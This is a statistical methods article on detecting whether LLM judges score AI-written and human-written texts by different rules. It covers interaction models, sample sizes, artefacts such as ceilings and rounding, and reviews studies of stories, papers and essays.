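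Researchers can drop texts that have no counterpart in the other group, but their conclusions then apply only to the texts that remain. They can also ask models for rougher, shorter or stranger texts to supply the missing counterparts, though these may not resemble what models normally write.

### How many texts the test needs

Estimating an interaction can take 16 times as much data as estimating an average effect, according to a rule of thumb from the statistician Andrew Gelman (*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, 2023). With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the average effect. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, the signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter as large, and making up for that takes 4² = 16 times as much data. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average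 effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. When it does detect one, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

The smaller the interaction, the more texts it takes to detect. In the worked example, originality has an average weight of 0.35, and its weights for AI-written and human-written text differ by 0.3. Testing for that difference takes about 5.4 times as many texts as testing whether originality matters at all. If the weights differed by only a quarter of the average weight, it would take 64 times as many.

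For a rough sample size, suppose the judge's scores vary around the formula with a standard deviation of 1 point, half the texts are by people, and originality has a standard deviation of 1.5 and is unrelated to the other features. An 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.3 then requires about 155 independent texts, and a *d* of 0.1 requires about 1,400. On these assumptions, a study with 200 texts, the number Tutone and colleagues used, could detect the larger difference but would usually miss the smaller one. If the study adds human ratings that are as noisy as the judge's, and the errors are unrelated, detecting a three-way term requires twice as many texts as detecting a *d* of the same size.

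A common shortcut is to test each group separately, but this doesn't show whether the weights differ. Suppose the weight of originality is 0.5 in human texts and 0.3 in AI texts, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the first weight is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the judge gives weight to originality only in human texts. The difference between the weights is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.28, which is well within the range of chance. The methods blog Data Colada lists treating separate tests as a test of the difference among the likely reasons why so many small studies of interactions seem to have worked.

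### Splitting a score gap into features and weights

Once researchers have a formula for each group, they can estimate how much of the score gap comes from differences in the texts' features and how much from differences between the formulas. Economists use the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition to do the same for wages. It splits the pay gap between men and women into a part associated with differences in education and experience and a part associated with differences in how much pay rises with each.

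Suppose that in the worked example the average human text has an originality of 6 and a length of 2, and the average AI text has an originality of 4 and a length of 5. The averages are then 5.2 for human texts and 5.3 for AI texts, a gap of only 0.1. To find the part due to features, multiply the differences in features by the human weights:

(4 − 6) × 0.5 + (5 − 2) × 0.1 = −0.7

The part due to the formulas is the difference between the scores they give the average AI text. The AI formula gives it 5.3 and the human formula gives it 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5, a difference of 0.8. The other part is −0.7, so the two nearly cancel and leave a gap of only 0.1.

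However, the result depends on which weights the researchers use to value the features:

| Weights used to value the features | Part due to features | Part due to the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| AI | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Average of the two | −0.1 | +0.2 |

With the human weights, AI texts have worse features, but the judge's treatment raises their scores. With the AI weights, they have better features, but the judge's treatment lowers their scores. Both results can be true because the rows show different comparisons. The first row shows how the average AI text would score under the human formula, and the second shows how the average human text would score under the AI formula. If a study reports only one row, its conclusion depends on which weights it used.

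Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, also warns that researchers often read the second part as discrimination, although it includes the effects of every unobserved difference between the groups. For a blind judge this is the same problem as before, since a difference in clarity alone could account for all of that part. Jann adds that dividing the second part further, into a gap in level and differences in weight, is meaningful only if the features have a natural zero. Length has a natural zero, but a rating of originality may not, and moving its zero point changes how much of the second part is attributed to level and how much to weight.

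Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, applied the method to human grading of essays by US school students. Students from better-off families scored 0.67 points higher on a six-point scale. They trained a separate model to predict each group's scores, then applied both models to the same essays by poorer students. The difference between the two scoring rules accounted for about 5% of the gap, compared with 69% for content and 26% for style. The 5% is an average over many essays, so larger differences in weight could have cancelled out. The corresponding test for an LLM judge would replace family background with whether a human or an AI wrote the text.

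### Comparing texts of equal quality

A related method in educational testing compares groups at equal ability instead of equal features. A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of the same ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For instance, a maths question in difficult English may be harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at maths.

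In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared students and chatbots as test-takers. Their main model has the same form as the basic model above, with ability as the feature and the chance of a correct answer as the outcome. A gap between the two groups that is the same at every level of ability is called uniform DIF, and one that changes with ability is called non-uniform DIF. They measured ability by each test-taker's score on all the other questions, so that the question under study couldn't affect that measure.

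For an LLM judge, the texts take the place of the test-takers and the reference score takes the place of ability:

judge's score = a + b × (reference score) + c × AI + d × (reference score × AI) + error

Suppose a judge gives human texts their reference score and gives AI texts 3 + 0.6 × (reference score). A mediocre text with a reference score of 5 gets 5 if a person wrote it and 6 if an LLM did. An excellent text with a reference score of 9 gets 9 if a person wrote it and 8.4 if an LLM did. The judge is generous to weak AI texts and distinguishes less between good and bad AI texts than between good and bad human texts. This model shows whether equally good texts get equal scores, and the feature model helps explain any difference.

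Zeinfeld and colleagues also checked how often their method produced false positives. They reran the analysis 50 times, each time replacing the chatbots with a random sample of students. On a university entrance exam, the regression method flagged no questions in any run. On a chemistry test, it repeatedly flagged a few questions that were poor measures of ability. Researchers can run the same check on LLM judges by repeatedly labeling a random half of the human texts "AI" and counting how often *d* appears significant.

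*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges with Matched-Pair Red-Team* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a system that applies DIF to the grader instead of the questions. It is designed for groups of learners, such as speakers of African American English, but the groups could instead be defined by whether a person or an AI wrote the text. The judge scores each response as it would in normal use, without access to the group tags, which are kept in a separate table. The system then joins the scores to the tags and uses human labels to compare groups at equal ability. It also tests pairs of equally competent responses written in different styles. Nobody can sign off the judge as fair if the evidence is synthetic or any check fails.

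Even if the judge cannot see the tags, the text itself shows dialect and often shows AI authorship. The ban on synthetic evidence would also need adapting because AI texts are synthetic, but the human texts and the reference scores would still have to be real.

The software package aiDIF combines DIF with the comparison between human and AI graders. Its manual, *Differential Item Functioning for AI-Scored Assessments* (Hait, 2026), defines a measure called differential AI scoring bias:

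bias = (AI grading − human grading, focal group) − (AI grading − human grading, reference group)

The package calculates this for each question, on a statistical scale of how easy the question is. For LLM judges, rubric criteria take the place of questions, and AI texts are the focal group. If switching from human graders to an LLM judge raises AI texts by 0.8 on coherence and human texts by 0.3, the bias on coherence is 0.5.

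Each grading condition has its own arbitrary zero point, so the measure can't separate a bias that is equal on all criteria from a difference in zero points. The package can estimate this common shift and subtract it by assuming that most criteria are unbiased. This would reveal a judge that especially favours AI texts on coherence, but would hide one that favours them equally on every criterion. Reference scores on the same scale as the judge's are better for finding a general preference for AI texts. The measure also concerns score levels, so testing for different weights still requires the feature model.

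### A protocol

1. Write down the features, the model and the smallest *d* that would matter before scoring anything, and calculate how many texts and prompts the test needs.
2. Collect texts by people and by several models on the same prompts, and check that the two groups overlap in their features.
3. Have people who don't know the origins rate the quality of every text. Measure the features without using the judge.
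4. Have the judge score each text several times without labels, and average the scores.
5. Fit the model with all the interactions, test them jointly, and cluster the errors by prompt. Report the gap at several realistic combinations of features.
6. Fit the same model to the human ratings and test whether the judge's differences in weight are larger than people's.
7. Repeat the analysis with a random half of the human texts labelled "AI", to measure the rate of false alarms.
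8. If a difference remains, add plausible missing features and curved terms, then rewrite texts to change one feature at a time and have the judge score them again.

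## How a single scoring rule can look like two

The interaction model can return a large *d* even when a judge applies one formula to every text. The large value may come from the limits of the rating scale, the range of texts in the sample or errors in the measured features.

### Ceilings, floors and rounding

Take a judge that scores essays from 1 to 5, where quality runs from 0 to 10:

score = min(5, 1 + 0.5 × quality)

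The "min" caps the judge's scores at 5. Human essays of quality 2, 4 and 6 get 2, 3 and 4, so quality has a weight of 0.5. AI essays of quality 8, 9 and 10 all get 5, so quality has a weight of 0. The regression gives a *d* of −0.5, as if the judge ignored quality in AI essays. For the judge that gave every AI story a 5 on six dimensions, every feature would have a weight of 0 in AI stories on those six.

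The simplest check is to count how many texts in each group have the highest or lowest possible score. Researchers can then see whether the effect persists among texts with scores further from those limits. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), a study of how earlier scores influence a judge, made this second check after finding that scores fell. Scores near the upper limit fell somewhat more, but scores further from it still fell by 0.227 points on average, so the limit could not explain the whole effect.

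For comparing weights, it is better to select the texts for this check by reference score than by the judge's own score. An AI essay of quality 8 has an underlying score of exactly 5. If the judge's scores vary from run to run, that essay scores below 5 only when the variation is downward. Dropping every essay that scored 5 would therefore keep essays like this one only when their scores came out too low, which would distort the weight again.

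The bottom of the scale can cause a similar problem. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots reinforce users' one-sided attachment to them, had two judges score the same responses. The first rarely gave a 0, so its average for the control conversations was 1.207, compared with 0.289 for the second. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, but the difference between treatment and control was negative in 8 of 24 comparisons under the first judge and in only 1 of 24 under the second.

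Rounding can also create an interaction in the middle of the scale. Suppose one more supporting example raises the judge's underlying score by 0.4 for every essay. A human essay that goes from 3.3 to 3.7 rises from 3 to 4 after rounding, while an AI essay that goes from 3.6 to 4.0 stays at 4. These differences average out if the underlying scores are spread evenly, but not if each group's scores cluster around a few values.

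*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal et al., 2026) measured how often rounding misleads statistical tests for interactions. The team was studying whether LLMs rate fictional people differently for combinations of identities, such as gender and caste, than the separate effects of those identities would predict. They built datasets with no interactions and rounded the ratings to whole numbers. On average, rounding alone moved about 3 of the 738 combinations far enough from the sum of their separate effects to be detectable. Existing tests flagged at least one combination in 73% to 100% of the datasets, compared with 20% for the team's own test.

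### Curved rules and narrow ranges

A ceiling is an extreme case of a curved rule. In a gentler case, a judge starts every essay at 4, gives 2 points for the first supporting example, and gives each further example half as much as the one before:

| Supporting examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.75 |

If the human essays have 0 to 2 examples and the AI essays have 2 to 4, a straight line fitted to each group gives each example a weight of 1.5 in human essays and 0.375 in AI essays. But the judge would give an essay with four examples 7.75 whether a human or an AI wrote it.

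To check for this, researchers can add a curved term, such as the square of the number of examples, with the same coefficient for both groups. If *d* then falls to about zero, a single curve can explain the scores. But the groups here overlap only among essays with two examples, so a single curve and two straight lines fit almost equally well. The best evidence would come from scoring human essays with three or four examples and AI essays with none or one.

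A narrow range of quality in one group causes a different mistake, even when the rule is a straight line. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.5 in both groups and the judge's scores vary around the rule with a standard deviation of 1. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 among the human texts, its correlation with the score is 0.71. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 among the AI texts, the correlation is only 0.24. Someone who compares these correlations would wrongly conclude that the judge gives quality less weight in AI texts. Standardizing each feature separately within each group causes the same error, so researchers should compare weights in the original units.

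In a simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%, but a common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu recommends calculating the same statistic on error-free scores. For 180 specially constructed answers scored by a real LLM judge, the coefficient was 0.5231 on error-free scores and 0.5223 on the judge's scores, so it measured little about the judge. Researchers who compare correlations can run a similar check on the human ratings. If those also correlate less with quality in the AI texts, the narrow range of quality is a likely reason.

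A narrow range also makes the weight less precise. In the example above, the standard error for AI texts is four times as large as for the same number of human texts, so equal precision would require 16 times as many AI texts.

### Missing features and noisy measurements

Like the difference in clarity in the previous section, a feature that rises with length in only one group can make a judge seem to use two formulas. Suppose a judge ignores length and gives 0.2 points for each specific fact. Human essays contain two more facts for every extra hundred words, while the extra words in AI essays are only padding. If researchers measure length but not facts, an extra hundred words will appear to add 0.4 points to a human essay and nothing to an AI essay. The false weight on length in each group is the weight of the missing feature multiplied by how much that feature rises with length in that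 group.

When researchers don't know which feature is missing, they can check whether length predicts the expert ratings equally well in both groups. Length is often correlated with quality. Zhu constructed answers so that superficial cues would be weak, but the number of sentences still correlated with the true score at 0.63, so a judge that scored only the content would have appeared to reward length.

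The missing feature can also be the item itself. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested whether the wording of the instructions changed the effect of race on LLM decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. An apparent effect disappeared when the comparison used only shared applications. The estimates were then −0.01 and −0.02 rating points, and both intervals included zero. This is another reason to have people and models answer the same prompts.

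Measurement error weakens a feature's estimated weight. If the errors are random, then

estimated weight = true weight × reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in the measurements that reflects real differences. Suppose originality has a true weight of 0.5 in both groups, but raters find it harder to measure in AI texts. With a reliability of 0.9 for human texts and 0.5 for AI texts, the estimated weights are 0.45 and 0.25. To check for this, two people can independently rate the originality of the same texts. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their ratings estimates the reliability, and dividing each weight by it gives 0.5 in both groups. With several features the correction is harder, because error in one can change the weights of others.

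The reliability of originality ratings also depends on how much the texts differ in originality. If raters make equally large errors in both groups but the AI texts differ less, error makes up more of the variation in the AI texts' ratings, and the estimated weight on originality falls further for those texts. A narrow range of originality therefore leaves the estimated weight unchanged only if the ratings contain no error.

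Using an LLM to measure the features doesn't guarantee equal errors on AI-written and human-written text. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that when LLM judges checked software fixes, the judges' error rates differed across successive versions of the AI agents that wrote the fixes. Averaging the judges' answers reduced the errors but did not remove this difference.

Error in the reference score can also create a false preference. Suppose human essays average 5 and AI essays 7, and the expert ratings have a reliability of 0.8. Among essays that the experts rated 6, the human ones are more likely to have been overrated, because 6 is above their average, and the AI ones underrated. The true quality of these essays averages 5.8 for the human ones and 6.2 for the AI ones. A judge that scored every essay at its true quality would therefore appear to favour AI essays by 0.4 points.

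### Severity, halo and new versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested LLM judges for faults that examiners have long known in human markers. Its hypotheses and analyses were pre-registered before data collection. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, the national school-leaving exam, and each judge scored each essay three times. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 student essays in English. The audit measured three things that could be mistaken for origin-dependent weighting, but it can't show such weighting itself because it didn't compare human texts with AI texts.

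The largest was severity, or how strictly a judge marks. On ENEM's 1,000-point scale, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 below, a spread of 219. Yet all the judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference in severity doesn't change any weight on an unlimited scale. On a limited scale, it determines which texts reach the limits. Here is the judge from the ceiling example beside one that is two points stricter:

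| Judge | Human essays (quality 2, 4, 6) | Weight | AI essays (quality 8, 9, 10) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| Stricter | 1, 1, 2 | 0.25 | 3, 3.5, 4 | 0.5 |

The first judge's scores seem not to depend on quality among AI essays, and the second judge's scores seem to depend on it twice as much among AI essays as among human essays. The judges differ only in severity, and neither scores an essay differently because of whether an AI or a human wrote it. Two studies could therefore report opposite results because they used different judges.

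Severity may also vary with quality. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is illusory, because essays with very high human scores include some that the human markers overrated. To avoid that problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one marker's scores and compared the judges with a second marker. The judges still compressed the differences between weak and strong essays on two of the four essay sets, but they didn't on the third, and they exaggerated the differences on the fourth. If AI essays are mostly strong and human essays more mixed, compression that is greatest at the top would reduce the apparent weights for AI essays.

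Halo is the tendency for a judge's overall impression to affect its scores on every criterion. Suppose that, for every essay, a judge's originality score is half true originality and half an overall impression based on fluency. In human essays, fluency rises by one point with each point of true originality, while AI essays are all equally fluent. An extra point of true originality then raises the originality score by 1 point in human essays and by 0.5 points in AI essays.

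Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that LLM judges show more halo than trained people, but the judges and the people scored different essays on different criteria. When both scored the same essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human markers. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the second comparison was not pre-registered. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 on the audit's correlation measure.

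The third problem is that judges change between versions. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and rose by 125 between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. All five version changes in the audit shifted severity. If researchers scored human essays before an update and AI essays after it, the shift would look like an effect of origin. If the new version also spread its scores 1.3 times as widely, a weight of 0.5 would become 0.65. Scoring both groups in random order with a single version avoids this. In a longer project, researchers can detect changes by rescoring a fixed set of essays. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest took about 100.

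Calibrating judges against human scores reduces their error only modestly. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and adjusting the spread of scores as well reduced it to 154. Subtracting a constant doesn't change any of a judge's weights. If people wrote all the calibration essays, the correction also may not suit AI essays.

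Using a panel of judges doesn't solve the problem if they share an error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an example in which six judges from six providers agreed fairly well with human raters. The judges' averaged scores indicated a difference in writing quality between two conditions, but the real data contained no significant difference (p = 0.47).

### Other scales, pairs and models

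A finer scale removes most of the rounding. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. On scales of 0–1 and 0–100, their average error was equivalent to 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 on the coarser scales. But if the judge gives every good essay a 95, a finer scale doesn't remove the ceiling. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that scores bunch near the top, with frequent ties, and proposes averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. A judge that gives 70% probability to a 5 and 30% to a 4 would score the text 4.7. The average can distinguish two texts that both got a 5, though no text can score above 5.

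Changing the scale can also change the results. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models rate the same texts on 16 scales. Changing one element of the scale, such as the number of points, moved scores by about a tenth of the range on average and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the range. Researchers should therefore choose the scale in advance and repeat the analysis on another, rather than search for one that removes the interaction.

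Pairwise comparison avoids the ceiling more directly, because a judge can prefer one of two essays that would both get a 5. Researchers then estimate a weight for each feature, which is how much it changes the log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). These weights also depend on how random the choices are. If a judge's choices between AI essays are twice as noisy as its choices between human essays, all the weights for AI essays will be about half as large. Noise is a more likely explanation if every weight shrinks by the same factor than if only some do. Researchers should also show the judge each pair in both orders.

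Another option is a statistical model that accounts for the scale's limits. A Tobit model treats a top score of 5 as "5 or more". *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of people's attitudes to policy risks, fitted both a Tobit model and an ordinary regression and found no sign that a ceiling had hidden its effects. Ordinal models treat scores as ordered categories, so the step from 4 to 5 need not be as large as the step from 2 to 3.

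However, no model can recover information that the scores don't contain. In the ceiling example, a Tobit model can show only that all three AI essays deserve at least a 5, which is compatible with many different weights. Using the weight from the human essays would assume the equality that researchers want to test. A model can also fit smoothly without measuring quality well. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) found that judges gave high ratings to 97.5% of answers known to be correct when they were shown the correct answer, but to only 73.3% when they weren't. The model that combined their ratings showed no sign of this problem, so researchers should include some texts of known quality.

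Two weights may be equal in one unit and unequal in another. Suppose better evidence raises one group's chance of passing from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 93%. The first rise is much larger in percentage points, but the two are almost the same in log-odds. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) describes ordinary differences between differences as problematic for limited outcomes such as pass or fail. A sensible way to report such a result is to calculate it in several units, as *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) did for one interaction, using percentage points, log-odds and the share of errors removed. The interaction was positive in all three, though its implied size varied.

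Comparing only human and AI texts whose features overlap requires fewer assumptions about the shape of the scoring rule. In the ceiling example, though, no texts overlap. When some do, they tend to be the best human essays and the worst AI essays, and measurement error makes them look more alike than they are.

### Simulating a judge with one rule

All these artefacts raise the same question: how large a *d* would this set of texts produce if the judge applied one rule to all of them? Researchers can estimate it by simulation:

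1. Fit a single rule to all the texts, with curves if necessary but no terms for origin.
2. Use it to predict a score for every text, keeping each text's real features and origin.
3. Add random variation like the judge's own, then round the scores and cut them off at the limits of the scale.
4. Fit the interaction model to the simulated scores and record *d*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times and see how often the simulated *d* is as far from zero as the real one.

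With little random variation, the simulated values for the judge in the ceiling example would cluster near −0.5. A real *d* of −0.5 would then not be evidence of a second rule.

Labelling a random half of the human texts "AI", as recommended earlier, can't replace this simulation. Both halves have the same range of quality and reach the ceiling equally often, so the artefact doesn't appear. Shuffling the real labels has a similar weakness, because it also removes the feature differences between the groups.

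Rahul and colleagues' results show how much the choice of simulated data matters. A common criterion counts a combination of identities as special if its ratings are further from the average than those of either identity alone. On data with shuffled identities, this criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations. On data that kept each identity's separate effect and removed only the interactions, it flagged an average of 0.03. To make the second kind of data, the team kept the predictions of a model without interactions and randomly reversed the sign of each leftover error. They didn't round the results again, which may be why their own test, which uses the same method, still gave false alarms in 20% of the rounded datasets. Step 3 is included for this reason.

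The simulation can rule out only the single rule that the researchers put into it. If they fit a straight line to a judge with a curved rule, the real *d* may look impossible under a single rule even though the curve explains it. To account for a missing feature, they have to add it to the simulation and guess how it varies in each group. And if every AI text is better than every human text, some single curve will always fit both groups as well as two separate rules do. The researchers can then distinguish the two explanations only by collecting better human texts and worse AI ones.

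## What judges do with unlabelled AI and human texts

Several studies have given real judges a mix of human and AI work. They provide a fair amount of evidence about differences in scores between the two, but very little about how much weight the judges give each criterion.

### Stories

The stories that Tutone and colleagues collected are the clearest case of an LLM judge scoring AI and human text differently when human readers don't. The human stories came from a Reddit forum where users write stories based on premises that others post. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote none of the AI stories. It scored each dimension in a separate call to limit the halo effect. For comparison, 115 people gave 441 sets of ratings, about 2.2 per story.

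On a five-point scale, people gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference well within chance. The judge gave them 4.90 and 5.00. Subtracting the average for human stories from the average for AI stories gives the gap on each dimension:

| Dimension | Gap in people's ratings | Gap in the judge's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 |
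| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |

On the first four of these dimensions, the judge's gap between AI and human stories is at least three times as large as people's. On elaboration and creativity, it is no larger than people's because the judge gave every AI story the maximum score of 5. The human stories averaged 4.86 and 4.90, so the gap could not have been larger.

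The translations weaken the comparison. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in Italian. Each AI model had translated its own stories, while Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones. A model may correct spelling mistakes and smooth awkward phrasing when it translates, so some raters may have read more polished versions of the human stories. In that case, people's ratings understate the difference between the original texts, and the judge's gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

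### Scientific papers

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review with 100 human submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. For each submission, an AI agent wrote a paper from the same keywords. The agent predicted its results instead of running experiments, and the team capped its claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper. Three 2026 models reviewed all the papers. Each paper went through three reviews, a rebuttal, three revised reviews and a summary review. Its final score was the average of the seven reviews' ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10.

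| Reviewer | Average, human papers | Average, AI papers | Pairs the human paper won | Pairs the AI paper won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% |

The differences in average score are small, but they matter near the acceptance threshold of 6. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted 71% of the AI papers and just under half of the human ones.

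Style probably explains part of this. When an LLM rewrote 40% of the text of human papers but kept the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase about as large as the gaps in the table.

Matching papers by keyword makes their topics similar but not their quality, so Li and colleagues also had people compare the 15 pairs in which the reviewer models had favoured the AI paper most, by about 0.8 points on average. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science took part, and two of them compared each pair without knowing who wrote the papers. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 comparisons and the AI paper in 10, and called three ties.

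People therefore didn't share the models' strongest preferences. But the check is weak evidence about the average gap across all 100 pairs, because the team chose the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of AI. Suppose a judge favours neither group, makes random errors, and scores 100 pairs of equally good papers. In some pairs it will happen to overrate the AI paper and underrate the human one, and those pairs will have the largest gaps in favour of AI. People who compare only those pairs will see no advantage for the AI papers, so the judge will look biased towards AI even though its errors are random. The 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the human papers would make the same judge look biased towards humans. Checking both sets would help to tell a noisy judge from a biased one, and a random sample of pairs would be better still.

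The human check is also small. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about a quarter of the time, even if all the comparisons were independent. On the other hand, the team removed figures, references and appendices to hide who wrote each paper. This may have made the human papers look less complete, but people still preferred them more often.

The meaning of "equal quality" is also unclear here. A paper with invented results is worthless as science, however well it reads, and neither the models nor the annotators could tell from the text that the results were invented.

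*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared fully LLM-written reviews of ICLR 2025 submissions with human reviews of the same papers. The LLM's ratings exceeded the human ratings by no more for papers written with an LLM's help than for other papers.

Both results could be right, because the AI papers in Li and colleagues' simulation were generated entirely by AI, whereas papers written with an LLM's help may contain mostly human research and a good deal of human prose.

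*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* also found that the LLM reviewer was most lenient toward weak papers, and would have accepted some that people rejected. This leniency can look like a preference for AI text. Suppose a reviewer adds 2 points to any paper that people would rate 3, and half a point to any they would rate 6. If the AI papers are mostly 3s and the human papers mostly 6s, the reviewer will seem about 1.5 points more lenient toward AI papers, even though it adds the same amount to equally good papers.

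The most extreme disagreement between judge and experts is in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which tested AI systems that write literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen model acting as judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. Elo ratings summarise who tends to beat whom, and a gap this large means the judge would almost never pick the human draft. The judge did agree moderately with the experts (correlation 0.55) about which drafts covered the expected papers. *LitReview Arena* attributes the reversal to the judge mistaking model-like fluency for quality, which is plausible, but the rankings alone can't confirm it.

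### Gaps from a fixed formula

A scoring system can produce a large gap between AI and human texts even when it applies the same weights to both. Park and Han's Korean essay study is an example, although its raters were people. Each essay's total was the sum of its scores on 16 criteria, and spelling and register accounted for nearly half of the LLM essays' lead. All 72 ratings of the LLM essays' spelling were at the maximum, so spelling distinguished the LLM essays from the students' but not from each other.

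The raters agreed least on some of the criteria where students did best. The reliability of their averaged scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.82 for the total, but 0.41 for content creativity and 0.23 for natural Korean phrasing.

The study also contains an interaction between school level and authorship that probably comes from the writers. Between elementary and high school, the average score rose 21.5 points for student essays but only 5.4 for LLM essays, which the models were told to write at the same school levels. A regression would show an effect of school level four times as large for student essays. The simplest explanation is that a model told to write like a child still spells and organises an essay like an adult. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because there were only two student essays per level.

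*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used e-rater, an automated scoring engine for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, to score 2,000 essays by ten models from 2023 and 2024. E-rater uses a fixed formula based on features such as grammatical errors, organisation and word length, so it is not an LLM judge. Its developers calibrated it on human essays, and it agrees well with human raters on those. Expert raters also scored the 2,000 essays, from 0 to 6, without knowing that any came from AI.

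| Writer | Experts | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | +0.65 |
| Gemini | 4.78 | 5.08 | +0.30 |
| Llama (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | +2.22 |

The experts scored GPT-4o's essays 2.85 points above Llama's, but e-rater's gap was only 1.28 points. Zhong and colleagues explain that AI essays combine nearly faultless language with shallow content. In human essays, good grammar tends to come with good arguments, so a formula based largely on language can predict quality. In AI essays that link is much weaker. An LLM judge that relied heavily on fluency could likewise overrate AI essays and understate the differences between them, even if it had not identified them as AI-written.

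### Correlations that mix the two groups

Tutone and colleagues also compared how the judge's and people's creativity ratings related to ten other dimensions. People's creativity ratings rose with all ten, most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's creativity ratings correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise or usefulness.

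These correlations pool the human and AI stories, so they can't show that the judge uses different criteria for the two groups. Separate correlations wouldn't help, because the judge gave every AI story the same creativity score. The pooled correlations do suggest that the judge and people use different criteria, but the evidence for this is also limited. The 100 human stories averaged 4.90, so they lost only about ten points in total, and a handful of stories determines what the judge's creativity score appears to follow.

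Pooling can also create a correlation that exists in neither group. In Li and colleagues' data, longer papers scored lower (a correlation of −0.19) and papers with a more varied vocabulary scored higher (0.28). The reported p-values correspond to about 200 papers, so these correlations seem to combine both groups. The AI papers were shorter (about 4,600 words, compared with 5,500 for the human papers), had a more varied vocabulary and scored higher. Even if the reviewer models ignored length, the pooled data would show shorter papers doing better.

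### Results split by origin

Some analyses do separate the two groups, and a few of the differences look like different weights.

Tutone and colleagues compared people's and an LLM judge's scores for stories with how predictable the stories' wording was. For human-written stories, both sets of scores mostly fell as the wording became less predictable. For AI-written stories, people's scores had almost no relation to predictability, and the judge's rose very slightly as the wording became less predictable. But the judge's scores for AI stories varied on only five dimensions, and four of those averaged 4.9 or higher. The fifth was usefulness, which the rubric defined as how well the story responds to its premise. The judge's prompt had a slot for the story but none for the premise, so it is unclear what the usefulness scores measured.

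Li and colleagues counted words such as "risk", "bias", "failure" and "limitation" in each abstract. Human-written papers with more of these words tended to get lower scores, while AI-written papers with more of them tended to get higher scores.

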